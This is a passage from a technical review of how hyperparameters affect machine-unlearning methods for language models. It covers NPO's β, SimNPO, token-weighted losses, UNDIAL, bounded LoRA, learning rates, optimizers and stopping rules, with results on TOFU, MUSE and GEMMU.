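The last factor is the gradient of gradient ascent, so NPO is gradient ascent with a weight on each example. The weight is 1 at the start, whatever the value of β, and shrinks as $\Delta$ grows. If β goes to zero, $e^{\beta\Delta}$ goes to 1 and the weight stays at 1, which is gradient ascent. For small β, the loss itself is approximately

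$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}\approx\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2-\Delta+\frac{\beta}{4}\Delta^2$$

The constant does not affect training, and $-\Delta$ is the gradient-ascent loss plus another constant. The quadratic term penalizes large drops, with a strength proportional to β.

The table shows how much β matters. Its last two columns come from a simplified model in which each update lowers the log-probability by 1 under gradient ascent and by the current weight under NPO.

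| β | Weight at $\Delta=10$ | Drop at which the weight is one half | Drop after 100 updates | Drop after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient ascent) | 1 | never | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.755 | 22 | 44 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 0.538 | 11 | 29 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 2.2 | 9 | 14 |

An answer whose log-probability has dropped by 10 keeps about three quarters of its original weight when β is 0.05, but almost none when β is 0.5. In the simplified model, the drop $\Delta$ after $t$ updates is roughly $\log(2\beta t)/\beta$, so it grows ever more slowly.

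Zhang and colleagues proved a result of this kind for logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier, trained by plain gradient descent. They measured how far the classifier's outputs on the forget examples moved from their starting values. This distance grows linearly with the number of updates under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. The bound for each example also includes a factor of $1/\beta$. The proof assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, that the inputs are linearly independent and nearly orthogonal, and that the inputs and starting weights are bounded. For NPO it also assumes a learning rate of at most 1.

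Language models do not meet these conditions. Answers about the same author share names and phrases, so forgetting one affects the others, and most unlearning runs use AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. The theorem also proves only that NPO diverges slowly, not that it stops diverging.

### What is known about β in practice

Zhang and colleagues swept β on a toy problem with 16-dimensional inputs, 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. When they lowered β from 1 to 0.01, NPO's path approached that of gradient ascent, as the formula predicts. They did not publish a similar sweep on TOFU.

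Later papers disagree on the default β for NPO. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, give the original recommendation as 0.1 and search between 0.05 and 0.2. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses 0.9 and also calls this the original default. At $\Delta=10$, a β of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.0002, about two thousand times smaller than the weight at a β of 0.1. Two baselines labeled "NPO with default settings" can therefore be very different methods.

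A high β can also stop the forgetting too soon, because $\Delta$ adds up over all the tokens of an answer. In a 40-token answer, a $\Delta$ of 10 is a drop of 0.25 per token, which lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to about 0.77. The model would still write that token, but with β at 0.5 the answer has already lost 99 percent of its weight. Length has other effects too, since a longer answer contributes more terms to the gradient. In the NPO run that Fan and colleagues examined, the model forgot shorter answers less well.

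### Length and margin in SimNPO

SimNPO puts the average surprise per token in the place of $\Delta$. Write $a=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/|y|$, which is zero for a perfectly memorized answer and 1 when the tokens have an average probability of about 0.37 (a geometric average). The same differentiation gives the weight on each example's gradient:

$$w_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta a-\delta}}$$

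The formula contains no reference model, so an answer the model never knew well, with $a=1$ at the start, has a second factor of only 0.15 when β is 2.5 and the margin is zero. NPO would start the same answer at full weight.

The margin $\delta$ and β enter the formula together, so at $a=1$, a β of 4.5 with a margin of 1 gives the same weight as a β of 3.5 with no margin. Raising the margin from 0 to 1 also increases the weight of a memorized answer by 46 percent at the beginning of the run, much as a larger forget weight would. Someone who varies only one of β, the margin and the forget weight may therefore attribute an effect to the wrong setting.

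The literature has no common range for β either. Yang and colleagues searched from 2 to 3, and Dorna and colleagues tried 3.5 and 4.5. With $a=1$ and no margin, the second factor is 0.24 when β is 2 and 0.02 when β is 4.5.

### Weighting each token

NPO and SimNPO give one weight to a whole answer. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) gives each token its own weight, $p^{\kappa}$, where the exponent $\kappa$ is a hyperparameter. Papers write it as α or β, which have other meanings here. If the weight is treated as a constant during differentiation, WGA has the same gradient as a loss of $p^{\kappa}/\kappa$ per token. That loss cannot fall below zero, and as $\kappa$ approaches zero, its gradient approaches that of gradient ascent. The exponent thus plays the same role as NPO's β.

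SatImp, the method of Yang and colleagues, multiplies two such weights:

$$w_{\text{SatImp}}=p^{\kappa_1}(1-p)^{\kappa_2}$$

The first factor shrinks as the model forgets a token. The second is small for tokens the model is sure of, on the theory that less predictable tokens carry the facts. With the recommended exponents of 5 and 1, the weight peaks at only 0.067, when $p=0.83$.

The push on a token's logit is $1-p$ under gradient ascent and $p^{\kappa}(1-p)$ under WGA. Its largest possible value is 1 under gradient ascent, while under WGA it is 0.25 when $\kappa=1$ and 0.067 when $\kappa=5$. Raising $\kappa$ in a sweep therefore also weakens the forget loss relative to the retain loss, and a smaller forget weight might produce part of the same effect.

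Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed sweep of a loss's shape. They tried ten exponents from 0.01 to 5 on two models and all three TOFU splits, with the retain loss on and the learning rate fixed for each model. The table shows six of the ten exponents. Each cell gives extraction strength first on the retain set, where it should stay high, and then on the forget set, where it should fall.

| Exponent | Llama 2, forget01 | Llama 2, forget10 | Phi-1.5, forget10 |
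|---|---|---|---|
| before unlearning | 0.853 / 0.855 | 0.853 / 0.861 | 0.686 / 0.713 |
| 0.01 | 0.440 / 0.060 | 0.258 / 0.000 | 0.191 / 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.503 / 0.055 | 0.506 / 0.000 | 0.317 / 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.679 / 0.045 | 0.657 / 0.000 | 0.409 / 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.760 / 0.055 | 0.647 / 0.003 | 0.443 / 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.805 / 0.068 | 0.673 / 0.002 | 0.466 / 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.823 / 0.097 | 0.625 / 0.025 | 0.491 / 0.083 |

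Near zero, WGA is almost gradient ascent and severely damages performance on the retain set. From about 0.5 upward, the curve is fairly flat for Llama 2. If a passing run must keep at least two thirds of the original extraction strength on the retain set and reduce it to below 0.1 on the forget set, Llama 2 passes on all three splits from 0.5 to 5, a factor of ten. The smaller model, Phi-1.5, does so only from 2 to 5. The sweep ends at 5, so the upper limits may be higher.

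These ranges depend heavily on the measure. In the main comparison of the same paper, WGA on Llama 2 and forget10 has a utility of 0.63, close to the original model's, but a forget quality of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Extraction strength on the forget set was almost zero in that run, so the likely reason is over-unlearning. Yang and colleagues regard forget quality as a poor measure for this reason, since it penalizes a model for forgetting more thoroughly than the retain model. Someone who wants the text gone can accept that argument. Someone who wants a model that looks as if it had never seen the text cannot, and for that purpose an exponent of 1 fails on this split. (The paper's appendix gives WGA's exponent as 2, but the Llama 2 scores in the comparison are identical to those for an exponent of 1 in the sweep.)

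The same paper tests the opposite weighting, $(1-p)^{\kappa}$, which grows toward 1 as a token is forgotten. On Llama 2 and forget01, the forget set still scored 0.56 with an exponent of 5, so the model had forgotten little. On forget10, the forget set fell to zero at every exponent, and the retain set never scored above 0.29. A plausible explanation is that memorized tokens start with almost no weight, so the model forgets little in a short run. Forget10 has ten times as many examples and updates, which would give forgetting time to accelerate.

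The exponent mattered more when each weight covered a whole answer than when it covered a single token. Raising the exponent from 0.01 to 0.7 increased the retain score on forget10 from 0.08 to 0.73 with answer-level weights, and from 0.26 to 0.66 with token-level weights. At 0.7, more of the forget set also remained with answer-level weights (0.18) than with token-level weights (0.001).

Choosing the important tokens by hand made less difference. Yang and colleagues labeled the tokens that carry the facts in TOFU's answers and gave them four times the weight of the others in NPO with a retain loss. On forget10, extraction strength fell from 0.209 to 0.193 on the forget set and from 0.718 to 0.713 on the retain set.

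The SatImp paper leaves out the sweep of SatImp's own two exponents, which is in the code repository instead. It does say that the method "remains parameter-sensitive, similar to previous approaches".

### A bounded loss can still ruin the model

A loss with a lower bound is not always safe. Yang and colleagues also ran these methods without a retain loss. On forget10 with Llama 2, removing the retain loss lowered utility from 0.61 to 0.28 for NPO, from 0.61 to 0.20 for SimNPO, and from 0.63 to zero for both WGA and SatImp. In the exponent sweep without a retain loss, the retain score on forget05 and forget10 stayed below 0.004 at all ten values, so none of them worked.

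One reason is that NPO, SimNPO and WGA reach their minimum only when the forget answers have zero probability, whereas a retain model gives unfamiliar answers a low but ordinary probability. These losses flatten as the probability approaches zero, but they never start to rise.

The optimizer is probably another reason. AdamW scales its steps to the recent gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant barely changes the steps, as Zhang and colleagues note. If the gradients of all forget examples shrink at about the same rate and there is no other loss term, AdamW largely cancels the shrinkage and the steps stay large. A retain loss changes this because its gradient does not shrink along with the forget gradient, so smaller forget weights reduce the forget loss's share of each step, as intended. If this is right, β and $\kappa$ work mainly by shifting the balance between the two losses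 and moving weight from forgotten examples to remembered ones.

### Forgetting the wording but keeping the fact

All the weights so far depend on the probability of one exact answer. Probabilities must sum to one, so lowering this one raises those of other answers, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that these are often paraphrases. They ran NPO on forget10 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. When asked which language an invented author writes in, the model originally answered "English" in a longer sentence. After unlearning, it answered "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the new answer was 0.20.

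This is a problem for any rule that reduces an example's weight once its wording has become unlikely. NPO's weight can shrink while the fact is still in the model, and raising β makes it shrink sooner. Gradient ascent also shifted probability to paraphrases at first, but its later updates lowered the probability of the paraphrases and everything else, and the model ended up repeating the word "always".

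Li and colleagues add the model's own likely answers to the forget loss. BS-T penalizes the most probable tokens at each position, while BS-S penalizes whole answers sampled from the model. BS-S scored best on forget10 by a small margin. Its combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.61, 0.63 and 0.64 on models with one, three and eight billion parameters, compared with 0.58, 0.62 and 0.63 for NPO. But the user has to choose the number of sampled answers and their share of the loss. BS-T requires a mixing weight and the number of tokens to penalize.

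### UNDIAL's fixed target

UNDIAL trains the model toward a fixed target distribution. The gradient with respect to the logits is the model's current distribution minus the target distribution, so it reaches zero when the two match. Past that point, further training pulls the model back toward the target. Dong and colleagues therefore argue that UNDIAL is robust to hyperparameter choices and that users can safely stop a run at any time.

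Their main test used the news part of MUSE with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. They tried learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ with strengths $s$ of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and tracked the KL divergence between the unlearned model and MUSE's reference models on the forget and retain sets. All runs settled at a stable value. By contrast, NPO at first changed little on the forget set, then unlearned briefly and collapsed.

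The experiment supports the claim that UNDIAL converges. It is weaker evidence for a wide working range, because a run can converge to a poor model. In one of the two panels, strengths of 2, 4 and 8 ended about equally far from the reference on the forget set, but larger strengths ended further away on the retain set, so raising the strength reduced utility with little gain in forgetting. Dong and colleagues did not show GA and NPO over a matching grid of settings, so the experiment does not establish how much more tolerant UNDIAL is.

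The same paper reports numerical results from a second experiment, which used the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model and text it was known to have memorized. Extraction likelihood measures how many three-token sequences the model reproduces, and MAUVE measures how closely its writing resembles human text, with 1 as the best score.

| Method | Strength coefficient | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE |
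|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| Gradient ascent | 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| NPO | 2 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL | 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL | 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL | 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

NPO and UNDIAL perform nearly the same at their mildest settings. At the next setting, NPO ruins the model's writing, while UNDIAL lowers the MAUVE score by about a third. UNDIAL's score then hardly changes between settings of 10 and 30.

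That plateau follows from how the target is calculated. Take a memorized token with a probability of 0.999. A strength of 3 lowers its target probability only to 0.98, so the model should still produce it. A strength of 10 lowers the target to 0.04, and a strength of 30 lowers it to practically zero. Strengths of 10 and 30 therefore train the model toward nearly the same target. UNDIAL does tolerate large strengths, but tripling the strength in that range is a much smaller change than doubling NPO's coefficient. At the low end, the strength matters a great deal, and the right value depends on how firmly the model has memorized the text.

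Independent evidence is indirect. In the OpenUnlearning search, the highest learning rate for UNDIAL was six times the highest for NPO. This is consistent with a loss that can take large steps without collapsing. It also suggests that UNDIAL may need larger steps to forget enough, in which case a learning rate copied from NPO would leave it under-trained. However, a search range is weaker evidence than a published sweep, and the retain loss added in OpenUnlearning may itself prevent some collapses. There is good evidence that UNDIAL rarely collapses, but the claim that it forgets well across a wide range of settings still comes mostly from its developers.

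### Bounding the weights instead

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, keep the gradient ascent loss but limit how far the model's weights can move. To show why a limit is needed, they prove that if the loss grows without bound in a multilayer network under pure gradient ascent, the logits do too. If the activations entering the last layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must then grow without bound. If they don't, the gradients become arbitrarily large at some updates. The proof leaves out the retain loss, but in their experiments the weights grew excessively even with one.

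Their remedy works with LoRA. Ordinary LoRA adds a correction $AB^{\top}$, the product of two narrow matrices, to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$. Garg and colleagues pass each entry of the product through a bounded function $\phi$:

$$W=W_0+\phi(AB^{\top})$$

The method applies either the hyperbolic tangent or $\sin(\omega\,\cdot)$ to the weight correction, so no entry of the correction can exceed 1 in size. It does this only in the feedforward layers, because the weights of the attention layers grew far less. The method does not suit full fine-tuning, where the bounded function would have to act on the original weights and would destroy what they store.

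Garg and colleagues tested models with 125 million to eight billion parameters on TOFU, MUSE and a data-extraction benchmark. On TOFU, they report that forget quality stays high across LoRA ranks (the width of $A$ and $B$) and exceeds that of earlier LoRA methods by orders of magnitude. This stability is useful because LoRA users have to choose a rank anyway.

Users must also choose the bounded function. The hyperbolic tangent leaves small corrections almost unchanged and limits only large ones. The sine multiplies small corrections by $\omega$, which resembles raising the learning rate, and the larger values of $\omega$ worked best in the reported tests. Users would therefore have to tune $\omega$ and the learning rate together. The limit also doesn't determine when the model has forgotten enough. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the forget answers' probability until the corrections reach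 their bounds, and the model need not behave like a retain model at that point.

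## Learning rate, optimizer and number of epochs

Most unlearning methods place no limit on how far the weights can move, so the distance depends mainly on the learning rate, the optimizer and the number of updates. If the weights move too little, the model keeps the targeted knowledge, and if they move too far, it loses other knowledge as well. Every fine-tuning method requires choosing these three settings. The best learning rates for two methods on the same model can differ by a factor of 200.

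### How far the weights can move

AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, show what remains without the averaging and the weight decay:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{g_t^2}}=w_t-\eta_t\,\text{sign}(g_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient for one weight at update $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The weight moves by exactly $\eta_t$, however large or small its gradient is. After $T$ updates, its distance from its starting value is at most the sum of the learning rates:

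$$|w_{\text{end}}-w_{\text{start}}|\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

TOFU's forget10 split has 400 question-answer pairs, so a batch size of 32 gives about 13 updates per epoch, or 130 in ten epochs. Over those 130 updates, AdamW can move a weight by up to about 0.0013 at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, or 0.0065 at 5 × 10⁻⁵. A weight moves that far only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout the run, and it stays near its starting value if the sign keeps changing. These limits are approximate because a single AdamW step can exceed the learning rate.

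Many runs also change the learning rate during training. Choi and colleagues raise it from zero to its peak during the first epoch, then lower it linearly to zero over the remaining nine, so the average is half the peak. With a peak of 10⁻⁵, a weight can move by only about 0.00065 over the whole run. Two papers that report the same learning rate may therefore differ by a factor of two in how far the weights can move.

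The effect of a given learning rate and number of epochs also depends on the size of the forget set. Maini and colleagues require the computation used for unlearning on TOFU to grow linearly with the number of forget examples, which a fixed number of epochs satisfies. But ten epochs on forget01 contain only about 13 updates, so at the same learning rate the weights can move only a tenth as far as on forget10.

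The next table gives the peak AdamW learning rates that Choi and colleagues selected for the one- and three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models from nine values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The larger model had twice as many updates because its batch size was 16 instead of 32.

| Model and split | Updates | GradDiff | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, forget01 | 13 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
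| 1B, forget05 | 63 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1B, forget10 | 125 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3B, forget01 | 25 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3B, forget05 | 125 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3B, forget10 | 250 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

For GradDiff and RMU, the best learning rate falls as the number of updates rises, but not in proportion. Between the first row and the last, the number of updates grows to 19 times its initial value and GradDiff's learning rate falls to a quarter, so the weights can move about five times as far. Larger forget sets seem to need more movement, so it would be wrong to keep either the learning rate or the total distance the weights can move constant.

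The rates for NPO follow the opposite pattern. On forget01 with the smaller model, NPO at 10⁻⁵ scored 0.33 for removing memorized text, whereas retain models score about 0.65 on the larger splits. Its utility, calculated from the published scores, was about 0.61, the same as before unlearning. The run forgot too little and lost no utility, so a higher rate from the same grid should have improved it. Choi and colleagues attribute NPO's weak result on forget05 to slow convergence, but the usual remedy for that is also a higher learning rate. Their AdamW baseline for NPO on the two smaller splits therefore looks undertuned.

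A simple model from Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, helps explain why the distance has a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the score on the targeted knowledge has to fall by $r$, and moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes that score by at most $Kd$. Forgetting then requires $d\ge r/K$. Suppose also that the model is already close to its best on other knowledge. Moving the weights can improve that knowledge by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$, while the overlap between the two kinds of knowledge costs at least $\mu d^2/2$. The net loss of other knowledge is then

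$$\text{loss}\ \ge\ \frac{\mu}{2}d^2-\varepsilon_0 d$$

If $\varepsilon_0$ is zero and the user accepts a loss of at most $C$, the distance must satisfy

$$\frac{r}{K}\ \le\ d\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\mu}}$$

If the left side exceeds the right, no learning rate works. The inequality gives necessary but not sufficient conditions, since a run can move the right distance in a bad direction. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the quadratic cost is a strong assumption, because it applies to movement in every direction.

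They also argue that knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove, because restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes it without harming other knowledge. This is true if the model only needs to keep what it knew before fine-tuning. On TOFU, restoring those weights would also remove knowledge of the authors that the model should remember.

### Learning rates in the GEMMU search

Chew and colleagues built GEMMU, a benchmark for removing knowledge that image-and-text models learned in pretraining. It covers 139 concepts across four subjects, which are people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They applied each unlearning method to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B for eight epochs with LoRA, and tried four learning rates per method. For each rate, they took the best epoch on each subject and averaged the difference between the retain and forget scores.

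KL minimization combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. LLMU also uses gradient ascent, and trains the model on forget prompts paired with unrelated answers. SCRUB trains the model's predictions to differ from those of a frozen copy on the forget set and to match them on the retain set. The table lists the learning rates in units of 10⁻⁶, with the selected ones in bold.

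| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | **1**, 5, 10, 50 | 1, **2**, 5, 10 |
| GradDiff | 1, 5, 10, **50** | 1, 2, 5, **10** |
| KL minimization | 1, 5, 10, **50** | 2, 5, 10, **20** |
| NPO | 1, 5, **10**, 50 | 1, 2, 5, **10** |
| RMU | 5, 10, 20, **50** | 5, 10, 20, **50** |
| LLMU | 10, 20, **50**, 100 | 10, **20**, 50, 100 |
| SCRUB | 10, 20, 50, **100** | 10, 20, 50, **100** |
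| "I don't know" training | 10, 50, 100, **200** | 10, 50, 100, **200** |

On LLaVA, the selected learning rates run from 10⁻⁶ for gradient ascent to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for "I don't know" training. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the old answers without limit, so a low rate limits the damage to the model. "I don't know" training is ordinary fine-tuning on a new answer, and 2 × 10⁻⁴ is a common rate for fine-tuning with LoRA. Because the objectives differ, a shared rate would favor one method over another, and the ranking of RMU and KL minimization does reverse when the shared rate changes.

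These numbers are not comparable with the rates for TOFU above, which come from full fine-tuning. LoRA's correction is the product of two matrices, one of which starts at zero, so the same learning rate produces a different change in the model's weights. The batch size of 2 also gives sixteen times as many updates per epoch as a batch size of 32 would.

The "I don't know" method shows the clearest threshold. Chew and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-VL could still supply the missing word in questions about a pictured fruit. At learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, accuracy on the forget set was essentially unchanged after eight epochs. Doubling the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁴ made the model forget. The comparison covers only one subject, one type of question and one seed.

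This sweep shows a lower limit on the effective learning rate but no upper limit, because the only value that worked, 2 × 10⁻⁴, was the highest one tested. Even that value was only partly successful. Averaged over the four subjects, Qwen3-VL answered 86.4 percent of the text-only multiple-choice questions on the forget set correctly, compared with 86.3 percent before unlearning. Its multiple-choice accuracy on images from the retain set fell from 87 to 54 percent. A higher learning rate might remove more knowledge, but it might also do more damage.

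Six of the eight selected learning rates on LLaVA and six on Qwen3-VL lie at an edge of their grid, and all but one of these twelve are at the upper edge. The best rate may therefore lie outside the range searched, and the table's bold numbers are often only the limits of that range. For example, KL minimization at 5 × 10⁻⁵ on LLaVA lowered the forget scores by 45 percent on questions with images and by 71 percent on questions without them. The search on Qwen3-VL stopped at 2 × 10⁻⁵, where the method lowered them by only 2 and 3 percent. It is unclear from these runs whether KL minimization fails on Qwen3-VL or the grid stopped too early.

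Chew and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately from method-specific settings. They first varied RMU's steering coefficient, NPO's β and SCRUB's forget weight at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, then fixed those settings and varied the learning rate. They chose learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RMU and 10⁻⁴ for SCRUB, five and ten times the rate at which they had chosen the other settings. If the settings interact, as they did in the SimNPO grid described earlier, the search may have missed a better combination.

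Despite these gaps, the search shows that bad settings are common. Chew and colleagues plotted every configuration on LLaVA by how much it lowered the forget and retain scores. Many lowered both by about the same amount, so they damaged the model without specifically affecting the forget set. For the strongest methods, the selected configurations lowered the forget score far more than the retain score.

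### GradDiff's narrow window

Changing the optimizer may widen the range of learning rates that work. Choi and colleagues tested this by comparing AdamW with four other optimizers, using GradDiff on forget05 and the three-billion-parameter Llama model. Sophia uses an estimate of the loss's curvature but, like AdamW, scales each weight's step separately. The other three, Muon, KLShampoo and SOAP, treat each weight matrix as a whole.

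The matrix-based optimizers approximate the following update. The gradient for a weight matrix $W$ is itself a matrix, $G$, and it factors into $U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds a strength for each pair of directions. The update keeps the directions and gives all of them the same strength:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top$$

For an input vector of length 1, this changes the layer's output by at most $\eta$. A sign update to an $n \times n$ matrix can change it by $\eta n$ in the worst case. For the attention matrices that Choi and colleagues describe, $n$ is 3,072. AdamW limits how far each weight moves, but many small movements in the same direction can add up to a large change in the layer's output.

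Choi and colleagues scored each run by the harmonic mean of its memorization, privacy and utility scores. Very low learning rates left the forget set memorized with every optimizer, and very high ones destroyed retained knowledge. With AdamW and Sophia, the training objective fell to large negative values once the learning rate exceeded a narrow range, which can happen because GradDiff's forget loss is unbounded. With the matrix-based optimizers, the objective fell smoothly and leveled off.

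Choi and colleagues divided each optimizer's learning rates by its own best rate and its scores by its own best score. This normalization matters because the same learning rate does not produce the same movement under different optimizers. The matrix-based optimizers stayed above 90 percent of their peak scores over a much wider range of learning rates than AdamW and Sophia, and SOAP had the widest range. The paper plots these ranges but does not give their widths as numbers.

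However, tolerating a wide range of learning rates is of limited use if the best score is mediocre. The best scores in this setting were 0.65 for SOAP, 0.57 for Sophia, 0.56 for Muon and KLShampoo, and 0.54 for AdamW, while the retain model scored 0.74. The standard deviations over three seeds ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. SOAP's lead is well outside this variation, but Muon and KLShampoo did no better than Sophia at their best rates, so their advantage is tolerance to the learning rate.

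The three parts of the score changed differently as SOAP's learning rate rose. Removal of memorized text improved and then dropped sharply, because at high rates the model gave wrong answers much higher probabilities than right ones. Similarity to the retain model under privacy attacks was best in the middle of the range. Utility fell, then rose slightly at the highest rates because the model had begun to repeat "I don't know", which the fluency measure hardly penalizes. Utility alone could therefore make this collapse look like an improvement.

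The learning rate selected for GradDiff with SOAP was also 2 × 10⁻⁵ on both models and all three splits, while the rate selected with AdamW varied between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. A user who cannot search for a new learning rate every time may value this consistency more than high peak performance.

Part of SOAP's lead may come from the grid of learning rates. On forget10 with the larger model, GradDiff scored 0.38 with AdamW at its selected rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.61 with SOAP. The AdamW model had forgotten little, and its utility of 0.63 was close to the original 0.67. The next rate in the grid was 10⁻⁵, which presumably scored worse because it damaged the model too much. On forget05, Choi and colleagues also tried 7 × 10⁻⁶, which was Sophia's best rate. A similar value on forget10 might have improved AdamW's result. That would be consistent with the claim that AdamW's window is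 narrow, since only a narrow window could fall between two points of the grid.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the update matters apart from its size. They raised the strengths in $\Sigma$ to powers ranging from 1, which gives the ordinary momentum direction, to 0, which gives the matrix-based one, and rescaled all updates to the same average size. On forget10 with the smaller model, utility averaged over learning rates rose as the strengths became more equal, most of all for GradDiff. This supports their explanation, but they reported only utility for this experiment, and weaker forgetting could account for some of the gain.

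SOAP's extra tolerance requires more time and memory. On forget05 with the larger model, a GradDiff run took 8.7 minutes and 37 GB of GPU memory with SOAP, compared with 4.1 minutes and 15 GB with AdamW. A user could try two learning rates with AdamW in the time of one SOAP run. SOAP also does not fix GradDiff's objective. In examples from forget10, every GradDiff variant gave the wrong author for *Long Day's Journey Into Night* and named Australia instead of New Zealand as the first country where women could vote.

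### Longer runs with NPO and RMU

Choi and colleagues plot learning-rate curves only for GradDiff, so the curves do not establish whether NPO and RMU have a similarly narrow range of workable learning rates. Longer runs provide indirect evidence. Because SOAP takes more time per update, they ran AdamW and Sophia for more total time than SOAP and tracked the combined score throughout.

- With GradDiff, the scores of AdamW and Sophia rose briefly and then fell toward zero, while SOAP's leveled off near its peak.
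- With NPO, all of them rose to similar plateaus. AdamW and Sophia only took longer to get there.
- With RMU, AdamW and Sophia reached a modest peak and then drifted downward as the model lost retained knowledge. SOAP's score peaked higher and stayed there.

NPO thus tolerates extra updates much better than GradDiff, as its shrinking weight on forgotten examples would suggest, and RMU lies in between. But tolerating extra updates does not show that a method tolerates a higher learning rate. Many small steps give the retain loss time to correct damage, whereas a few large steps can ruin the model first. The narrow learning-rate window is therefore well supported for GradDiff with AdamW or Sophia, but these experiments leave it an open question for NPO and RMU.

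The selected learning rates for NPO and RMU also varied less with SOAP. With SOAP, they were always 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 3 × 10⁻⁵, while AdamW's ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Sophia's rates for RMU ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. The gain from SOAP is smaller for NPO and RMU than for GradDiff, and for NPO it partly reflects the weak AdamW baseline on the smaller splits.

### When to stop

The first TOFU experiments showed that training for more epochs does not bring steady progress. Maini and colleagues plotted each run's utility against its forget quality as training progressed, and the paths for GradDiff and the refusal-based preference method zigzagged. Utility first dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then gradually recovered while forget quality declined. The best stopping point therefore depended on which score mattered more. Those runs used early baselines with little tuning, so their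 exact paths are mainly of historical interest.

In ordinary training, a falling loss usually means a better model, at least until the model starts to overfit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, looked for the same relation in unlearning and did not find it. They unlearned the one-billion-parameter Llama model on forget10 with different seeds and learning rates. They then evaluated models at many points in weight space around and between the original and the unlearned ones. For each point, they computed the training loss and a deviation score:

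$$\text{DS}=100\sqrt{\text{ES}_{\text{forget}}^2+(1-\text{ES}_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

ES is extraction strength, so a model that has lost all the forget text and kept all the retain text scores zero. In the forget10 sweep of WGA's exponent, the original Llama 2 model scores 87. An exponent of 1 lowers the score to 35, but an exponent of 0.01, which also erases most of the retain set, lowers it only to 74.

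Across weight space, the training loss changed steadily in one direction, while the deviation score first improved and then got worse. A score based on word overlap showed the same pattern. For NPO and WGA, the score could change rapidly even when the loss changed little.

This is plausible because neither GradDiff's nor NPO's forget loss is lowest when the model best matches one that never saw the forget data. The total loss can therefore keep falling while the model loses knowledge it should retain.

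Yang and colleagues draw their evidence from maps of weight space rather than scores after each epoch. To connect the two, they assume that the squared deviation score forms a bowl around an ideal model. The score then falls at first along a straight path from the original model toward an unlearned one. If the unlearned model has gone too far, the score reaches a minimum along the path and rises again. Real training does not follow a straight line, and the approximation fails for collapsed models. Still, Choi and colleagues' longer GradDiff runs show the same pattern of rise and fall over time.

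Stopping when the training loss levels off is therefore a poor rule, and so is choosing the run with the lowest loss. The user needs to evaluate the model during the run and keep the best checkpoint. This need not take long. For the one-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues report 10.5 minutes for a GradDiff run, 2.7 minutes for a full evaluation and only 0.05 minutes for extraction strength alone. Checking extraction strength after each of ten epochs would add about half a minute. Extraction strength correlated strongly with their overall score, so it can be used to screen checkpoints before a full evaluation. If unlearning goes too far, the user can also average the model's weights with those of the original model.

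The evaluation questions should differ from the training examples. Chew and colleagues split each concept's images into training and test sets and rephrased the questions. In one of their examples, forget-set accuracy was lower on the training images than on new images of the same concept, while retain-set accuracy was higher. A stopping rule based on the training images would have ended training too early. They still chose the epoch using training images, because they had only five per concept, but they recommend a separate validation set where there is enough data.

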